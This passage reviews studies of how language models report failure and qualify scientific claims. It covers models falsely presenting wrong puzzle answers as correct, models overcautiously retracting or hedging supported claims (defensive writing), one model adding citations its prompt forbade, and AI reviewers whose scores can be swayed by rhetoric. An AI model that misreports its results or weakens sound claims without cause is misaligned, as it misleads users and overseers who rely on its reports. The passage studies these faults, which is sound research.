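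A model that has learned to admit failure may lose the habit when developers train it further. Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), using a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to say when it had failed, then gave it reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only random elements such as the order of the puzzles.

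The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. The average fell only slightly, from 68% before the training to 63% after it. Half of the models admitted more failures than the original and half admitted fewer, so reinforcement learning had an unpredictable effect on how often a model admitted its failures.

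Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. Across six such settings, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

These admissions were part of the main answer, so a user would see the difference. When a model didn't admit a failure, it either said nothing about it or presented the wrong answer as correct. Across the 20 models, these false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures.

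The instability probably arose because the training didn't firmly determine when the model should admit a failure. Feng and colleagues compared this habit with a harmless one, starting an answer with "Thanks for the question." When no rule governed the phrase, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When they taught models to use it only if the prompt ended with a particular marker, 19 of 20 still followed the rule perfectly after training.

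Caveats in research summaries could be just as fragile if developers reward other qualities and ignore the caveats. But the experiment used small models and puzzles with definite answers. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show such a large spread. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model did vary widely, although its puzzle scores also varied more.

The most direct remedy is to reward admissions, as OpenAI does with confessions. This has to start while the model still sometimes admits faults, because a reward can't reinforce something the model never does. Feng and colleagues instead penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. For the small Qwen model, this cut the standard deviation in admissions from 19 to 9 points, but left the average about the same and reduced the number of puzzles solved.

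A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters benefited more from the penalty. The share of its failures that it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it left unmentioned fell from 21% to 2%. It also solved slightly more puzzles.

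## When correction goes too far

A model that tries to remove overclaims can also weaken claims that the evidence supports. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues published the main study of this problem, which they call defensive writing. They define it as narrowing or questioning an author's claims without support in the material the writer had. The writer can either retreat from a claim or add an unsupported caveat or doubt (an ungrounded qualification).

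### Measuring defensive writing

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped write them. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed their implications. Twelve models, including eight successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, revised each paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. The models received only the paragraph and a phrase describing its place in the paper.

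In a second task, the models wrote such paragraphs themselves from the papers' evidence sheets, which leave out the authors' interpretations. The prompt for this task named a leading conference but didn't mention review.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each sentence with the material the writer had and gave it one of seven labels. Three of the labels count as ungrounded qualifications:

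- **Not-shown statement:** the sentence states what the results don't establish, as in "these gains do not by themselves establish that ..."
- **Ungrounded doubt:** it raises a limitation, an alternative explanation or a missing check that the material doesn't contain.
- **Generic scope:** it restricts a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

A limitation that does appear in the material has its own label and doesn't count. The main measure is then:

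Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × (sentences with one of the three labels) / (total words)

If a model's rewrites contain 20 such sentences in 4,000 words, the rate is 100 × 20 / 4,000 = 0.5.

The measure counts a caveat as ungrounded if the paragraph gave the model no reason to raise it, even if the caveat is true. For example, a warning that a method might fail on larger datasets could be right and still count as ungrounded. Only someone who reads the whole paper can tell whether the warning was useful.

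Liao and colleagues also tracked 482 claims from the original paragraphs. They call a claim softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings. They call it retracted if the rewrite contradicts it, describes it as not shown, or keeps only a narrower version.

### Which models wrote defensively

The table shows nine of the twelve models on the revision task.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
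|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The Claude and DeepSeek models added few ungrounded qualifications. The GPT models added more from GPT-5.5 on, and GPT-6 Astra added by far the most. Its summaries had about one for every 106 words, compared with one for every 2,500 in the originals, and most of them were statements that something had not been shown. Astra also retracted 38 of the 482 claims, while the other models almost never retracted any.

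The comparison between developers isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. But Opus's rate was still only 0.11 in a later experiment that used extended thinking and a similar prompt.

The 7.9% figure is also uncertain, because the number of retractions depends on who counts them. In a sample of the rewrites, DeepSeek-V4-Flash counted 11 retractions and two other models each counted 17. People who later checked some of Astra's rewrites counted fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. All three models found the most retractions in Astra's rewrites, so Astra's ranking is more reliable than the percentage.

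Astra also stood out when it wrote from evidence sheets. Its discussion paragraphs had 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and no other model exceeded 0.22. The sheets included every reported result, even those where a rival method performed better, so missing results can't explain the difference.

### The effect of the request

Liao and colleagues then varied what they asked for. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

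| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.2% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When asked only to polish the text, all 12 models stayed close to the original authors' rate of ungrounded qualifications. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, leading even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to add qualifications. However, Astra retracted about as many claims when asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, as it did after the request about peer review.

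The request to match each claim to the evidence resembles the instructions that reduced smoothing in long research reports. Here, Astra produced 0.39 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in response to it, about half the rate for peer review (0.77) but far above the rate for polishing (0.03).

One likely reason is that the models had only one paragraph to work from. A model can't judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim if the evidence is elsewhere in the paper, but it can still easily comply by adding a caveat. Singha Roy and colleagues' reports improved most when the models had both the instructions and the full documents. Liao and colleagues didn't repeat their test with the full papers, so this explanation remains a guess.

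Polishing isn't always harmless, though. The GPT models that Jha and colleagues tested removed hedges, perhaps because the request was also for "compelling" text.

### When a model reviews and revises

Another experiment used a method close to the plain request to list overclaims and fix them. A model acted as a peer reviewer and listed a paragraph's main weaknesses, then revised the paragraph to address them. It did this three times, each time starting from the latest version. The revision prompt stated that no new experiments were possible.

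| Writer | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Dropped after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 24% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never retracted claims in a single rewrite, but after one round of self-review they retracted 11% and 18% of them. In one paragraph, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties". The model's revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

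Some of this follows from the study's design. The model was prompted to address the criticisms, and without new experiments it could often do little except qualify a claim. Liao and colleagues also counted doubts from the model's own review as ungrounded. But Claude Opus 5.5 went through the same procedure and retracted only 1.2% of the claims in the first round, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the GPT results.

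Astra's fall from 25.3% to 17.4% is weak evidence that it restored claims in later rounds. The share of original claims missing from its text rose from 8% after the first round to 30% by the third, and some of the missing claims may be ones it had retracted earlier. Its rate of ungrounded qualifications also fell, from 1.87 to 1.67 per 100 words, but this was because its paragraphs grew from 248 words to 312. The number of ungrounded qualifications per paragraph rose from 4.6 to 5.2, so a rate per 100 words can make a text look less defensive when it contains more caveats.

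Claude also dropped many claims when revising. In later rounds it added new material, including citations to systems published after the original paper, even though the prompt had prohibited new citations.

### Whether the caution was justified

A retraction is a good correction if the authors had overclaimed. The evidence-sheet judge did not settle whether they had, so the better evidence comes from the two doctoral students who read the full papers. All 58 claims they checked came from rewrites Astra made in response to reviewers' likely concerns. The students agreed that Astra had changed 48 of these claims, and for 39 of those 48 they also agreed on how well the paper supported the original claim.

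| Students' verdict on the original claim | Claims changed | Both found the change warranted | Both found it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Explanation that the results can't settle | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both students classed 18 of the changes as full retractions. The retracted statements included eight overstated or contradicted claims and eight explanations, but no claim that both students found supported. The students agreed that 13 of the retractions were warranted and that one was unnecessary.

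One warranted retraction concerned a method for finding which words a model relies on. The authors had written that the method did well on datasets of short sentences because short sentences are easier to interpret. Astra called this explanation unproven in its rewrite, and the full paper never separates the effect of sentence length from the effects of other features of the datasets.

Astra unnecessarily changed a paper's description of plain-language summaries from the journal *eLife* as simpler than others. It wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but the authors had measured readability, and their scores supported the claim. Astra received only one paragraph of the paper, which may not have included those scores.

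The retractions were therefore better than chance, even though Astra hadn't seen most of the evidence. Perhaps it recognised kinds of claims that authors often overstate, such as untested explanations. However, 46 of the 58 claims were in the sample because DeepSeek-V4-Flash had labelled them as retracted, so the check can't measure how many overclaims Astra didn't retract.

The added qualifications were less useful. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is accurate but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

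The students considered 60% of the sampled caveats redundant, but that isn't a reliable estimate for all such caveats because the sample didn't match the usual mix of types. Some of the caveats they considered redundant might help a less expert reader. Still, about a quarter of the sampled caveats were warranted, so deleting every ungrounded caveat would remove some good ones.

### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

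Liao and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to review the rewrites and score them from 1 to 10. Astra's rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions, and 1.84 points higher for soundness. The other three models' rewrites also scored higher when they addressed reviewers' concerns.

The two kinds of rewrite differ in more than their caveats, so another model, Grok 4.7, deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points. The drop was larger when the deletions were longer, so some of it may reflect lost content. But even when Grok removed less than 15% of the words, the score fell by 0.41 points.

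Four doctoral students reacted differently. Each read 20 of Astra's paragraphs, half polished and half addressing reviewers' concerns, without knowing that the requests had differed.

| Students' average rating | Polished | Addressing reviewers' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of identifying the main claim (1 to 7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
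| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

Most of these questions differ from those the AI reviewers answered, and nobody asked the students whether the claims were sound. The closest match is how easily a reader can tell what the authors claim, where the students' rating fell by 0.33 points while the AI reviewers' clarity scores for Astra rose by 1.61 and 0.83 points. The cautious text took the students more effort, but they answered all the comprehension questions correctly for both versions, so it didn't measurably reduce their understanding. Four readers are too few to show how people in general would react.

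AI reviewers don't always prefer caution. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 full papers in several ways and gave the results to five AI reviewers. Framing claims and novelty more cautiously lowered the overall score by an average of 0.35 points, and narrowing the scope lowered it by 0.29. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that most of the model judges it tested marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the uncertain wording didn't make the answer wrong.

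Claude Sonnet 5 was a reviewer in both 2026 studies, so the choice of reviewer doesn't fully explain why the results differ. The amount of text reviewers saw may matter more. Liao and colleagues' reviewers judged whether claims matched the evidence in a single paragraph, where a claim supported elsewhere in the paper would look too strong. Li and colleagues' reviewers had the whole paper, and the cautious versions undersold its novelty. In either case, a higher score from an AI reviewer isn't good evidence that a revision made a text more accurate.

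### The cost of real caveats

Limitations that matter still belong in a summary. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviewed research on how people react when health communicators admit uncertainty. Acknowledging a study's limitations mostly didn't reduce trust and sometimes increased it. Exceptions included a scientist whom people trusted less after hearing them describe a result as "of limited significance".

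Caveats don't seem to discourage journalists from covering research. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* examined press releases that made causal claims about correlational research. Journalists covered 63% of those with a caveat (39 of 62) and 47% of those without (171 of 366). The comparison is observational, so it can't show that caveats attract coverage, but it provides no support for leaving them out.

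### Why a simple ban can backfire

OpenAI regards excessive caveats as a fault, at least in conversation. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a chatbot update with fewer "unnecessary caveats", partly because users had complained. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, suggests telling the model not to add unsolicited disclaimers or contrast a statement with an alternative that the user never raised.

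This kind of instruction can create new errors. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business-project drafts into formal reports, and another model counted the faults.

| Method | Defensive claims | Unsupported facts | Draft's claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| Plain request plus "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
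| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The ban removed most of the defensive claims, but the number of unsupported facts rose from 2 to 51. Counting only defensive claims would have made the ban look successful. Chang doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps the model replaced its denials with positive statements that also went beyond the draft.

In Chang's own system, one agent raises possible objections, another selects those that a reader would probably share, and the writer sees only the selected ones. This produced the best results in the table, but the much simpler method of telling the model that it didn't need to consider doubts or claims absent from the draft did about as well. With that instruction, the reports contained one defensive claim and kept 96% of the draft's claims. No human checked these counts, and keeping every claim is a poor goal if the draft itself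 contains spin.

### Four counts for a fair test

A test of any remedy for spin should start with a text in which people have already compared every claim with the full evidence and marked it as sound or overclaimed. After the revision, they need four counts:

- **Overclaims removed:** how many unsupported claims the revision deletes or reduces to what the evidence supports.
- **Overclaims missed:** how many remain. New overclaims and invented facts belong in this count too, because they also reach the reader.
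- **Sound claims weakened:** how many supported claims become more tentative, narrower or disappear.
- **Empty caveats added:** how many new qualifications tell the reader nothing useful.

The second count requires people to check the claims the model left unchanged, which the students in Liao and colleagues' study mostly didn't do. The third would show the harm done by false alarms like those from ScientistCrew's auditor, which flagged about five acceptable sentences for every overclaim it found. For the fourth, coders need the full article, because a caveat may be warranted even if nothing in the material the model was given supports it.

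In this invented example, a set of summaries contains 200 claims, of which 40 are overclaims and 160 are sound.

| Remedy | Overclaims removed | Overclaims missed | Sound claims weakened | Empty caveats added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge everything | 38 | 2 | 150 | 120 |
| Targeted revision | 28 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Hedging everything removes 95% of the overclaims, compared with 70% for the targeted revision, but most of the claims it changes were fine. Only 38 of those 188 claims needed changing (20%), compared with 28 of 36 for the targeted revision (78%). A score that counts only the overclaims removed would still favor hedging everything. *TruthfulQA* (2021) describes a similar problem with scoring truthfulness: a model that answers "No comment" to every question never states a falsehood, so a useful test must also measure how informative the answers are.

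Which remedy is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often it occurs. Hedging everything removes 10 more overclaims than the targeted revision, but it also weakens 142 more sound claims and adds 115 more empty caveats. It is therefore better only if one overclaim does more harm than about 14 weakened sound claims and 12 empty caveats together. That might be true of a false claim that a drug is safe, but probably not of a slightly overstated benchmark result.

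Coders also have to decide when a hedge removes an overclaim. In the invented breast cancer summary, changing "treatment A slows the disease" to "treatment A may slow the disease" makes the sentence compatible with the data. But the sentence still emphasises a benefit that the trial didn't show, and it omits the null result. If coders accepted every "may" as a correction, they would credit the remedy that hedges everything with removing spin that is still there.
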